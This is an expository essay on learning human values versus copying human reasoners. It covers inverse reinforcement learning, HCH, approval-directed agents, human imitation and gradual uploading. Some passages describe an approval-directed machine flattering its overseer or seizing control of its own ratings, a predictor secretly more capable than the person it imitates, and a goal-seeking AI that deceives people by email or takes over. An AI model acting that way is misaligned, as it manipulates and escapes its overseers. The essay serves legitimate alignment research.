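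A small change in the discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose a shaped reward gives the driver γΦ for entering the riverside district and takes away Φ when she leaves, one step later. The gain and loss cancel if the machine plans with the same γ as the driver. If Φ is 1,000 and the driver discounts at 0.95 but the machine discounts at 0.90, each visit is worth an extra 50 points to the machine.

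These are worst cases among all the reward functions that fit. A prior that favours modest numbers would make a liking for jams worth 8,999 points very improbable, and in practice a learner with such a prior may do quite well after a small change to the environment. But its success would then depend on the prior, which no amount of watching the driver could have shown to be right. Without relying on a prior, we can guarantee that the learner does well only in the original environment, where an accurate copy would have done just as well.

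### A doctor and a new drug

A doctor chooses between drugs by their chance of recovery and their cost. Her reward for prescribing a drug is

R = recovery − λ · cost

where λ, which is zero or more, says how much recovery she would give up to save one unit of cost. The observer knows all this except the value of λ. These are the drugs:

| Drug | Chance of recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 10 |
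| B | 0.5 | 20 |
| C | 0.9 | 60 |
| E | 0.8 | 40 |

For years she has had only A and B, and she always prescribes A. Its score exceeds B's by

(0.7 − 10λ) − (0.5 − 20λ) = 0.2 + 10λ

which is positive for every possible λ. Drug A works better and costs less, so a doctor who ignores cost prescribes it, and so does one who counts every penny. If she always picks the drug with the higher score, ten thousand prescriptions leave the observer's opinion of λ exactly where it was.

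Then C comes on the market. It beats A if 0.9 − 60λ is greater than 0.7 − 10λ, that is, if λ is below 0.004. If the observer started out thinking that λ was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.01, he still thinks so, and he gives C a 40% chance of being the drug she would want. A copy of her can't predict her choice any better, because none of her recorded choices included C.

It would help the observer to see her choose between A and E. She prefers E if 0.8 − 40λ is greater than 0.7 − 10λ, which means λ is below about 0.0033. If she picks E, λ is also below 0.004, so the observer can be sure she would pick C over A. If she picks A, he learns only that λ is at least about 0.0033. It could be 0.0035, in which case she would pick C over A, or 0.005, in which case she would stay with A.

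Reflection does not supply the missing comparison. If the doctor had spent a year on the choice between A and B, reading every trial and consulting her colleagues, she would still have chosen A, just as she would have after ten seconds. That year might well have given her a firm view about how much money a recovery is worth, but the view would not have affected what she prescribed, because none of her choices depended on it. The same could be true of much that a thoughtful person believes about matters that never come up in her everyday choices.

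### Watching in more than one environment

Offering the doctor drug E amounts to watching her in a second environment. According to Skalse and Abate, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a learner can reduce the ambiguity by combining information from several environments. The result concerns rewards that depend on the state and the action, but the jams on the bridge illustrate the idea.

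Let x be the driver's reward for a clear bridge and y her reward for a jammed one. Suppose an observer can work out from her choices that the bridge is worth −1 to her on average when 10% of trips meet a jam, and −5 when 50% do. Then

0.9x + 0.1y = −1

0.5x + 0.5y = −5

The only solution is x = 0 and y = −10, which is her real reward function. With either equation alone, the observer could not have chosen among the three rows of the table.

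The environments have to differ by enough and in the right way. If the share of jams were 10% in one month and 11% in the next, the two equations would still have one solution. But the observer finds the gap between x and y by dividing the change in the average by 0.01, so if each average is off by 0.05 in opposite directions, his estimate of the gap is off by 10 points. With shares of 10% and 50%, he divides by 0.4, and the same errors put his estimate off by only 0.25. In the doctor's case, adding a hundred new hospitals would not help the observer if they all stocked only A and B.

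Fu and colleagues instead dealt with the ambiguity by requiring the reward to depend only on the state. This can work with a single environment, but the data don't show that the demonstrator's values take this form. Varied data are better evidence, though an expert who has spent thirty years in one hospital may provide very little variety.

### The easy problem that is still hard

Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" gives a learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks that this problem remains wide open.

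The thought experiment also shows how value learning differs from copying. The table is already a perfect copy, so neither Coverage nor Accuracy can improve it, and anything still missing must be what the learner needs to do better than the person. According to Christiano, it needs a model of her mistakes. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a model that predicted her behaviour perfectly would only reproduce it, mistakes included. To do better, the learner has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, and the behaviour isn't labelled that way.

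Most existing models of error are as simple as the Boltzmann-rational planner. Christiano thinks such models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. In his view, people are not rational agents with some noise added, and describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is unlikely to be easier than describing all of their behaviour. He adds that a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people trying to learn human values are looking for.

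A theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann, from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), makes part of this exact. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give a short version. For any policy and any reward function whatsoever, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one such planner ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. A less artificial illustration takes two lines:

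maximise(−1 per minute) → takes the bridge

minimise(+1 per minute) → takes the bridge

A driver who always takes the fastest route may dislike delay and be good at avoiding it, or she may want delay and always fail to get it. Both explanations predict the same turn at every junction in every city, so observing her in more environments can't show which is correct.

Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve this problem. The second line is hardly more complicated than the first, since it only changes two signs, and the planner that ignores its input needs no reward function at all. Skalse and Abate describe the theorem's wider results as showing that a learner that infers the reward and the planner together, and favours the simplest pair overall, always has degenerate solutions available.

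People often work out what someone else, such as a taxi driver, wants. The theorem shows that to do so they must rely on something besides the person's behaviour, such as the assumption that other people are roughly like themselves and mostly get what they are after. A learner needs an assumption of this sort too, so it matters how wrong the assumption can be.

### Alice and the ninth day

The essay about Bob the smoker also describes Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait. If she works, she later receives a reward R, which is very slightly smaller for each day she has waited. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

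A learner that assumes Alice is optimal apart from random noise can explain this behaviour only as noise, because a rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, the learner assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that she doesn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she does write it, the learner infers that her choices were extremely noisy all along, and after nine days of observations its estimate of R is almost back to where it was before the first day.

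Many psychologists would say that Alice discounts the future *hyperbolically*, so that something d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of what it would count for today. Suppose k = 1, R = 8, and the reward arrives three days after she works. Working today is then worth −1 + 8/4 = 1 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 8/5 = 1.1, so she waits. The next morning she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, and she works because working is worth 1 and not working is worth 0. She leaves the work until the last day even though she cares about the paper eight times as much as she minds the work. The essay's second learner, which allowed for this kind of discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

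Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a more general learner of this type, which infers a person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one example, someone walks to lunch three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their learner gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because on one of the walks she seems to have set out for it and given in when she passed the doughnuts. This probability is not much better than even, but it rises if the learner's prior favours less random noise.

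The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar walks. The participants had seen earlier evidence that the walker liked the café and knew that she had accurate information, and they rated temptation as the best explanation. So people do reason this way about others, at least when explaining where someone chooses to eat. The experiment couldn't show whether their explanations were right, because the walker was a drawing on a grid and had no preferences to check them against.

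A learner that allows for human biases can still infer the wrong values if it assumes the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She has underestimated the work, a common error known as the planning fallacy. A learner that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might wrongly conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, even though its model of people is more sophisticated than that of the learner that could not explain Alice's behaviour.

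Even deciding what counts as a choice requires a theory. The essay about Bob describes a hypothetical video of two pilots in which someone attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. A program that labels actions in videos will either treat the punch as evidence of his values or not, and the value learner will then rely on that label without ever observing what went on in the pilot's head.

### Ninety-nine dull days

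A learner that infers the wrong values can even predict behaviour more accurately than one that infers the right ones. In another of the essay's examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that models her as pursuing the goal could be right every day, but if it gets her plan slightly wrong and makes two mistakes, it is right on only 98.

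A different scoring rule helps somewhat. Each learner gives probabilities for what she will do each day, and its score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what she actually did. If the first learner is 99% sure every day that she will do the boring task, its score drops sharply on day 100, when she doesn't. The learner that understands her then scores higher as long as it gives her actual behaviour a probability of at least 94.6% each day. This leaves more room for error, but it is still a demanding standard for a model of a human being, and it gets stricter as the plan gets longer.

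One can object that people study differently for an exam than for fun, so a learner that had identified the right goal would predict the details better. The essay accepts this as reasonable but cites language modelling as a warning. Linguists had good grounds to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better. Cases where the tree structure mattered were too rare to affect the score.

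The recordings may also leave out the result that a person was working towards. A website can log every evening that a student spends reading course notes, but it probably won't record that she passed the exam and got a job. Records of many people for a few minutes each are also much more common than records of one person for years, so a learner may be trained on many short stretches of work but never on a whole plan.

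Suppose a student does a boring task only to reach a goal, and a learner wrongly infers that she enjoys the task. If a short cut lets her reach the goal tomorrow, she will stop doing the task, but the learner will predict that she carries on. Learned values are supposed to be more useful than a copied policy because they predict behaviour when circumstances change, and misspecification undermines those predictions.

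### Learning the mistakes from data

Assuming a theory of human error is risky, but perhaps a machine can learn one instead. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated demonstrators in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal. Others were short-sighted, discounted future rewards hyperbolically, or underestimated or overestimated the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a version with added random noise. The researchers replaced the planner with a neural network and trained it to turn reward functions into behaviour as the demonstrator did.

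The impossibility theorem makes some assumption necessary, so the methods assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in all the grids. One method learned how a demonstrator plans from 7,000 grids in which it was given her rewards, and then inferred her rewards in 1,000 others. Another was given no rewards, but its network was first trained to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted to her planning while it inferred her rewards. The table shows how much reward a machine could collect by planning with the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum, averaged over all the demonstrators.

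| How the learner models the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes she is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes she is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learns her planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Starts from an optimal planner and adjusts | 86.4% |
| Starts from an untrained planner and adjusts | 2.6% |
| Uses an exact planner that assumes she is close to optimal | 71.9% |

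Learning the demonstrator's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The 2.6% result illustrates the impossibility theorem, because without assuming that the demonstrator was trying to get what she wanted, the learner could not infer what she wanted.

Shah and colleagues were nevertheless rather pessimistic. A neural network is only an approximate planner, and they thought the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner achieved 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the method that learned from known rewards achieved 86.9%. But averaged over all the demonstrators, the exact planner did worse than both successful learning methods, so their results seem a little more encouraging than their summary. The bigger problem is probably the assumption that a person errs in the same way everywhere. They themselves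 call it very strong, since people may have different habits of thought for different tasks.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner. They collect many examples of behaviour, each with the reward function behind it, and train a network to predict the reward function directly from the behaviour. The behaviour can be bad at achieving the goal, as long as it is systematically related to the goal. For example, someone who wants a cup moved may point at it, and most people will understand her even though pointing doesn't move the cup.

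The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a position or move an object to one. Scores run from 0, for getting no closer than at the start, to 1, for being at the goal the whole time. When the demonstrations were only gestures towards the place where the object should go, a machine trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods scored about zero. In a harder test, the demonstrator reliably drew circles around the wrong place. On the reaching task, the method still scored 0.93 with its full training data, while a clone ended up further from the goal than it began.

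This answers the impossibility theorem, because the labelled examples supply information that behaviour alone can't. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the method does as well as anyone could on the evidence. But that is not always good enough. Given a doctor who prescribes A over B, an ideal version of the method would return the average reward function among doctors who do that. If λ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the average is 0.005, at which A scores 0.65 and C scores 0.60. The machine would stay with A and be wrong about two in five of these doctors.

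The labels are also hard to get. In the full-size experiments, the network learned from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. On the circling demonstrations, 80 tasks with 100 labels each gave a score of 0.50 at reaching but only 0.02 at moving an object. If the labelled states missed a region that the machine later explored, the inferred reward could be badly wrong there. An engineer who sets a robot arm's goal knows the label, but labelling people's values would require somebody to know them already, at least for a good number of people. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest asking people to label goals or preferences, or estimating rewards from speech and facial expressions. This may be workable, but somebody would again have to decide which of a person's statements and expressions to trust.

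### How wrong the theory can be

No theory of human choice will be exactly right, so a value learner must use one that is nearly right. Skalse and Abate asked how much error the standard planners can tolerate. The assumption that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal tolerates none. The Boltzmann assumption still leads to the correct optimal policies in the environment where the learner watched, as long as the demonstrator takes every action occasionally and the best ones most often. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. But to rank all the other policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β.

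Alice fails this test because on most days her most likely action is to wait. Someone who has thought hard about her choices is more likely to pass. If she does, the action she takes most often in each situation is the best one, and a value learner can safely misjudge her mistakes. But a machine that copies her at a very low temperature will then also be optimal, because it always does what she most often does.

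Other errors are more serious. With the standard planners, if the learner is even slightly wrong about the transitions the demonstrator has in mind, or about her discount factor, there is no longer any useful guarantee about the inferred reward. People's beliefs about the world are often out of date, and researchers usually choose a discount factor without much evidence, so both errors must be very common.

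Skalse and Abate also show that if small changes to the reward cause only small changes in a planner's behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred values. Suppose a driver takes the bridge on 50.1% of trips because she very slightly prefers it. An observer who records 49.9% would infer the opposite preference. They acknowledge that their proof depends on people who hardly care either way, and that such cases may be unlikely. The same small error would not reverse the preference inferred for a driver who takes the bridge on 95% of trips. This result is therefore much less worrying than the ones about beliefs and discounting, which don't require the demonstrator to be nearly indifferent.

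### What a reflective demonstrator contributes

The copying argument assumes an experienced, reflective demonstrator, who should also make value learning easier. Experience corrects her beliefs about the roads, so the learner is less likely to mistake a false belief for a strange preference. If reflection also makes her less impatient and less prone to the planning fallacy, the simple planning models that researchers already use describe her better than they describe most people.

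Reflection doesn't always make a person look more rational. Evans and colleagues distinguish "naive" hyperbolic discounters, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, from "sophisticated" ones, who do. A sophisticated discounter walking to a café takes a longer route to avoid passing a doughnut shop. She understands herself better than a naive one and gets the lunch she wants, but a learner that assumed she was optimal might infer that she likes long walks, or that she was heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know had closed. A reflective person may have many such strategies for managing herself, and each is hard to interpret for an observer who doesn't know its purpose.

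Reflection also makes the doctor's mistakes rarer, so they reveal less about λ. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, she prescribes A over B 88% of the time when λ = 0 and 95% of the time when λ = 0.01, so an observer who knew β could estimate λ from how often she mistakenly prescribes B. If more careful thought raises β to 50, she becomes a better doctor to copy, but she prescribes A more than 99.99% of the time in both cases, and the observer would need an enormous number of prescriptions to notice any difference.

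The process of reflection may reveal more about a person's values than its result. Giles and Chan give an example in which a person chooses between two actions. One leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but the outcomes are sometimes switched. If they are switched half the time, the choice makes no difference, so someone who knows this reveals nothing about which fruit she likes. Someone who is still learning and gets an apple tends to repeat the action if she likes apples and try the other one if she doesn't, which reveals her preference. They also ran a simulation with four reward functions that lead a demonstrator who has finished learning to behave identically. The observer could find the right one by watching a reliable demonstrator who was still learning.

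A learning demonstrator isn't always more informative than a settled one. In a grid world, it was more informative when choices were noisy but less informative when they were reliable. The observer also has to know which kind of demonstrator he is watching. When Giles and Chan's observer treated a learner as settled, or the reverse, it did barely better than the 4% expected from guessing among the 25 possible reward functions. Still, the finding suggests that anyone who wants to learn a reflective person's values should record her while she is making up her mind. The month in which the driver tried both roads, complained about one and went back to the other could reveal more about the driver's values than the ten years of bridge crossings that followed.

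Someone could also learn the doctor's λ by asking her directly. She has presumably thought about what a recovery is worth, and she could say whether she would prescribe E if it existed. Her answer is only as good as her ability to predict herself, but reflection ought to help most with that. Someone could just as well ask her about C and add the answer to the data for a copy, but one good answer about λ can cover many drugs, including ones not yet invented, provided that she weighs only recovery and cost. Someone would have to ask her again about a drug that cures nearly everyone but leaves them too drowsy to drive for a month.

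## Letting the copy go on reflecting

The main reply to the problem of transfer is to copy the way the doctor deliberates as well as the choices she makes, and to let the copy deliberate about anything new. If a machine could think through the question of the drug that causes drowsiness as she would, nobody would have to go back to her about it.

The Coverage premise then becomes easier to satisfy. The doctor has never encountered this drug, but she has weighed benefits against side effects hundreds of times, read trials and argued with colleagues. Recordings of that work may be enough for a new problem that needs only familiar steps of thought in a new order, but are less likely to be enough for one that needs a kind of thinking she has never done.

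### Defining a conclusion that nobody computes

The oldest of these proposals doesn't run a copy at all. It is a version of indirect normativity, a term of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Indirect normativity* describes it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. It resembles the ideal-advisor theories, except that a machine has to be able to use the definition. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write one precise enough. Roughly, it works like this:

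1. Collect a large amount of data on how one person's brain responds to its inputs.
2. Use the simplest programs that fit these data to define how that brain would respond to any other input.
3. Describe an imaginary setting in which this person has as much time as she likes and an enormously powerful computer, and at the end writes down a utility function, which scores possible outcomes.
4. Build a machine that maximises the utility function she would write.

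The machine can reason about her conclusion without simulating her. The definition determines that conclusion, just as a formula can determine a number too large for anyone to compute. The machine might work out that she wouldn't want the city flattened long before it worked out what she would want instead.

The proposal works only if the simplest programs that fit the data behave like her in a setting unlike any in which she supplied data. She must also stay sane, and recognisably herself, for what might be thousands of imaginary years. Because the machine maximises whatever the definition picks out, a mistake in the definition would lead it to pursue the wrong goal with all its ability. Christiano doesn't consider this an adequate solution. He claims only that, as far as he knows, it was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without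 any caveats would not obviously have terrible consequences.

### Choosing what a person would approve of

Christiano's later idea of an approval-directed agent removes the distant goal. At each step, the machine estimates how highly a person, again called Hugh, would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent on Evans's slides about slow judgment works this way. The machine copies Hugh's considered judgments of actions, and Hugh needs to deliberate only often enough to provide training data.

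One attraction is that the machine has less reason to manipulate him. Suppose it can send Hugh a flattering message, after which he raises all his ratings by 0.2, or do some useful work, which he always rates 0.1 above the flattery. Without the message, he would give the flattery 0.5 and the work 0.6. A machine that maximised the rating it received would compare 0.7 for flattering him with 0.6 for working, so it would flatter him. An approval-directed machine compares how he would rate the two actions in the same circumstances. If it gives a probability p to sending the message, then

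expected rating of flattery = 0.5 + 0.2p

expected rating of work = 0.6 + 0.2p

and the work wins whatever p is.

This doesn't rule out every bad outcome. If the machine predicts that it will seize control of the ratings and then give the seizure the highest rating, the seizure has a high expected rating, so the machine may carry it out and make the prediction true. An outsider might try to set off this loop.

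Another problem is that the machine looks only as far ahead as Hugh does. If he can't see the point of a plan's first move, he rates it badly and the machine doesn't make it. Hugh therefore needs help with his judgments, and Christiano proposes that he get it from copies of himself.

### A doctor who consults herself

Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers questions exactly as she would if she had the same machine, and so on without end. Suppose the hospital gives the doctor an hour to answer whether it should replace drug A with the one that causes drowsiness.

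1. She puts two questions to copies of herself. How many more patients would recover? How many would be unable to work for a month?
2. The copy with the question about recovery reads the trial. The new drug cures 98% of patients and A cures 70%, so it answers that 280 more in every thousand would recover.
3. The copy with the question about work doesn't know, so it consults two further copies. One estimates that 300 patients in a thousand drive to work, and the other that two-thirds of those could get there some other way. The copy that consulted them answers that about 100 in a thousand would lose a month's work.
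4. The doctor weighs 280 recoveries against 100 lost months. She recommends the new drug, but would offer A first to any patient who can't afford a month without pay.

The answer took five hours of thought in total, though nobody thought for longer than an hour. If every person in the tree asked ten questions, the total would be 111 hours with two levels of copies below her, and 111,111 hours, or more than 55 working years, with five levels.

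Nobody can build an endless tree, so Christiano proposes to approximate it in rounds. A machine first learns to predict the doctor's answers. She then answers harder questions with its help, it learns to predict those answers too, and the process repeats. In each round, the machine copies only an hour of her thinking, including her sense of what to ask.

This works only if long reflection can be broken into short pieces. The question about the drug breaks up well. The lawyer's decision to drive a taxi is harder to break up, because he spent weekends in taxis to learn what the work was like, and a copy that had spent those weekends could pass on only a written report. Cohen, who helped design the imitator that asks when it is unsure, worries that if the real person always sits at the top of the tree, the training data will eventually contain nothing about the jobs lower down, such as preparing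 a good spreadsheet for a manager to read.

### Households at keyboards

Before he designed that imitator, Cohen had suggested imitating humans in very large numbers and at high speed. His plan is to put a group of people in a house with a computer and show them images, videos and audio files. Everything they type is an action, and everything that reaches them between actions is an observation. A learner finds the most probable policy given these recordings, and the designers then freeze it and run many copies faster than any person could work. Cohen hoped that the copies would write code, watch for dangerous projects and manage one another, and that enough of them could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly AI. He assumed that the true policy is among those the learner considers, and that the training tasks are close enough to the real ones.

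In a second version, the learner keeps learning as it acts. Before each action, it calculates how much it expects to learn from seeing what the people would do. If that amount is above a threshold, the people choose the action; otherwise, the learner does.

Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, questioned Cohen about whom the machine would imitate in this version. The machine works much faster than the household, so when the people take over they haven't seen most of what it has done. They have to read perhaps the last hundred actions, work out the purpose of those actions, and carry on. The machine then learns to predict people in that position. Dai concluded, and Cohen agreed, that a perfect imitation would behave like someone who is trying to write a good program but loses her memory between steps and has to rely on notes. Cohen pointed out that one step could be a large piece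 of the program. He also withdrew an earlier suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from a textbook.

A person with good notes and no memory can still do a lot of work. But reflection usually builds on itself, and if she rereads her reasons every morning as if a stranger had written them, she may not reach the conclusions she would have reached by remembering them and thinking about them over a year.

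### Predicting a text that nobody has written

A language model could also be used to predict the results of deliberation that nobody has recorded. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) consider treating such a model as a predictor of the text that would appear in the world under stated conditions. A user could supply the title page of a report that the doctor wrote after a year's study of drowsiness, and the model would continue it. The model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so no one has to record the doctor. It runs once for each report and is useful as long as it predicts what a thoughtful person would have written in those circumstances.

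The trouble is that a person may not be the likeliest author. Suppose the title page carries a future date, and the model gives a 90% chance that a human wrote the report and a 10% chance that an AI did. The user also states that the report solves a problem that one human report in 10,000 would solve, and one AI report in 100. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AI wrote it is then

0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 92%

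so the model mostly predicts the work of an AI, whose values might be anything. Hubinger and colleagues discuss conditions that make a human author more likely, such as an earlier date or a world in which AI progress has stopped, and they recommend not asking for much more than capable people could produce. This limits the method in the same way as the demonstrator's skill limits an ordinary copy.

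If the title page says that the report follows a year of study, the model still hasn't done that study. The doctor needed the year to find out what she thought, but the model has to produce her findings using only the computation it spends writing the report. It may predict the tone of a careful conclusion better than what she would conclude.

### Uploading by degrees

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth (2025) considers the most complete copy of a reasoner, an upload of the brain. He thinks that if someone scanned his brain and ran a faster copy on a computer, the copy would still want to protect his family and friends and would look after him. He is confident that a typical upload would care at least a little about the person it came from, though he expects near-perfect alignment only for some people. He also suspects that there is hardly any other way to build an agent that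 is smarter than a person and aligned with her, because a machine that served her in enough different tasks would have to keep consulting a model of her that would end up as detailed as an upload.

Since nobody can yet scan a brain well enough, he proposes building the upload gradually. A program learns to imitate one person from her behaviour and from data about her brain. Until its model of her is complete, it must act on its best guess about her interests and leave room for correction. After that, it acts as she would and can run faster as computers improve.

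The obvious way to train such a program has a flaw, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, explains by comparing a predictor to an alien actress. To predict what a person will do, the actress has to be cleverer than the person she plays. Running a simulation of the taxi driver once yields one turn, left or right. But training scores the learner on the *probability* that it gave to her turn, and to estimate a 70% chance to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 runs. For a whole paragraph of speech, sampling is hopeless. The learner therefore faces a harder task than simulating her, and training might produce something more capable than she is that merely plays her part. (Whether it would have hidden goals is a separate matter.)

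Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks it suggests a remedy. If the information the learner had fully determined a person's next action, one run of a simulation would be enough to predict it. He would therefore start by giving the learner recordings from the person's brain that almost determine her next action. As training went on, he would replace them with older and older recordings, so that the learner had to model how she gets from the recorded brain state to the action. He would also train the learner from scratch, since a large existing model might already be much smarter than she is.

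He says the biggest obstacle is keeping outside influences away from her. If what she does next depends on who rings the doorbell, the learner has to predict the callers as well as her, and it could become very capable at that. Her surroundings during training would have to be arranged so that the learner's data account for everything that reaches her. He isn't sure how difficult this would be in practice.

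### Small errors in a long deliberation

One of Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano's proposals is that small departures from perfect imitation may matter a great deal when many copies build on one another's work. Suppose each copy of the doctor answers 1% of questions wrongly, and any wrong answer spoils the final recommendation. In the tree of 111 people, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹¹¹, or about 67%. With 111,111 people, an error is almost certain.

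One reply is to check the answers. If three copies answer every question and the majority answer goes up the tree, the error rate per question falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of any error among the 111 answers falls to about 3%. However, three runs of the same model are likely to share whatever the model has got wrong about the doctor, and voting can't correct that. More thought may not help either if the fault lies in how the copy judges its own thoughts.

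Some errors also matter more than others. The lawyer might have stayed at his firm if he had spoken to the old partner first, so a copy that was slightly wrong about whom he would ring first could reach the opposite conclusion after its year of reflection. Cohen is more worried about such differences than about catastrophe. A model of a person would have to be extremely inaccurate to be indifferent to whether everybody dies, and people tend to pursue their aims lazily and with common sense, so a roughly accurate model should too. This seems a reasonable defence of the imitations' safety, but it doesn't show that they would reach the demonstrator's conclusions, which the copying argument requires.

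Even an exact copy would drift from its original. A commenter on Wyeth's proposal doubted that he still held his values of ten years earlier, and expected a copy running much faster to diverge quickly. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways in which their values change. The commenter attributed this endorsement 70% to tautology, since people judge the change by their new values, 20% to self-justification, and only 10% to agreement that the earlier self would really have given. The percentages are clearly guesses, but judging a change by the values it produced is circular. One could test for this by asking the original, before the copy starts, which kinds of change she would accept, although she can't foresee all of them.

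### People in strange circumstances

Dai has a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect copy. People are not reliably safe in extreme circumstances, and a copy's circumstances would be extreme in nearly every way. A copy that managed thousands of others might develop a taste for power. A copy that discovered its childhood memories were invented might panic, and nothing in the recordings would show how the real person would cope.

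Cohen answers by asking what the household would do if the machine called it in at that moment. If well-adjusted people wouldn't try to take over the world when they read the record, an accurate imitation of them wouldn't either. He doesn't expect such people to kill everyone, however strange things become. This test is useful for anything the designers can show the household. It is weaker for judging how power affects people, because someone who steps in for one decision knows she'll be back with the others that evening.

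Speed makes this worse. If a copy runs 10,000 times faster than everything around it, one day outside lasts more than 27 years for the copy. Wyeth agreed that this could drive an upload mad, but thought competent designers would avoid it. Other commenters worried about whom the designers would copy. One described a charming, almost entirely amoral executive and pointed out that a flawless copy of him would be just as amoral. Wyeth favoured uploading more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the rest could band together and enforce norms as they do now. Another commenter feared that private owners would abuse uploads that were hidden from everyone else and powerless to resist. Wyeth thought it too early to predict such a society in any detail.

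HCH partly avoids these dangers because each copy thinks about a question for only an hour, which is too little time to go mad or grow ambitious. But this limit also rules out reflection that takes months. A designer can keep the copy close to the conditions of the recordings or let it reflect for far longer than the demonstrator ever did, but longer reflection gives up much of what Coverage was supposed to secure.

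### What an accurate copy costs

Cohen's imitations would have to exist before anyone built the dangerous systems they are meant to stop, which Dai doubts is likely. An imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than a merely capable system, and it needs a lot of expensive data about particular people. It also has to reproduce details that serve no purpose, such as a picture that reminds someone of her childhood and changes what she does next. A machine that pursues a goal can model people as roughly as the goal allows. Dai thinks this might be why reinforcement learning produced human-level players of multiplayer video games before imitation did.

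Cohen replied that games are a special case. A program that learns by playing against itself gets a model of its opponents with almost no extra effort, because they play as it does. Outside games, a goal-seeking machine would need to understand how people think strategically and how they might be fooled, including in situations that never arise, before it could take over the world. An imitation has to model only a few people in the situations they actually face. If a goal-seeking machine needs h steps of training to predict people and h + d steps to take over the world, Cohen expects d to be much smaller than h. An imitation would need about h steps to work at a human level, so both kinds of machine would become possible at nearly the same time, and a careful team with a modest lead could build the imitation first.

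Dai was not convinced that killing everyone requires an accurate model of anyone. Even where a good model helps, the imitation uses it less directly. To deceive a particular target by email, a goal-seeking machine can test messages on its model of the target. The imitation models a household member, whose own idea of the target is much poorer.

Wyeth largely concedes that pure imitation would be less efficient than training a huge model on text and then applying reinforcement learning, probably by more than a constant factor. He hopes that people will pause the more dangerous methods, or that uploads running at high speed will find a way to improve themselves safely. The case for copied reasoners therefore seems to depend at least as much on whether developers can agree to wait as on imitation itself.

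### A copy that stops learning

All these proposals need the copy to deal with matters the demonstrator hadn't yet thought about, and a person who does that for long enough changes. She picks up new concepts and uses them to form others. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model normally retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

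In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued to Wyeth that imitation can capture a snapshot of someone, but not the process by which she comes to understand a new subject over weeks and months. His example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers would train it to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and record every stage. They would then train a second network on these recordings, freeze it, and test whether it could continue improving to 3500, where it would concede only about three points in a thousand games to the 2500-rated version. Byrnes felt very strongly that the second network would fail.

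Wyeth agreed about present methods but not about future ones. He thought an imitator could do it if it had the chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero. Gwern had suggested how a language model might do something similar in Go. The model writes out a position with an estimated value for each point, considers the 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each, and revises its estimates. This takes about 200 boards, which fit in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. But in Gwern's design the model then trains on its improved estimates. Byrnes did not object to that, because he was claiming that something has to change the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

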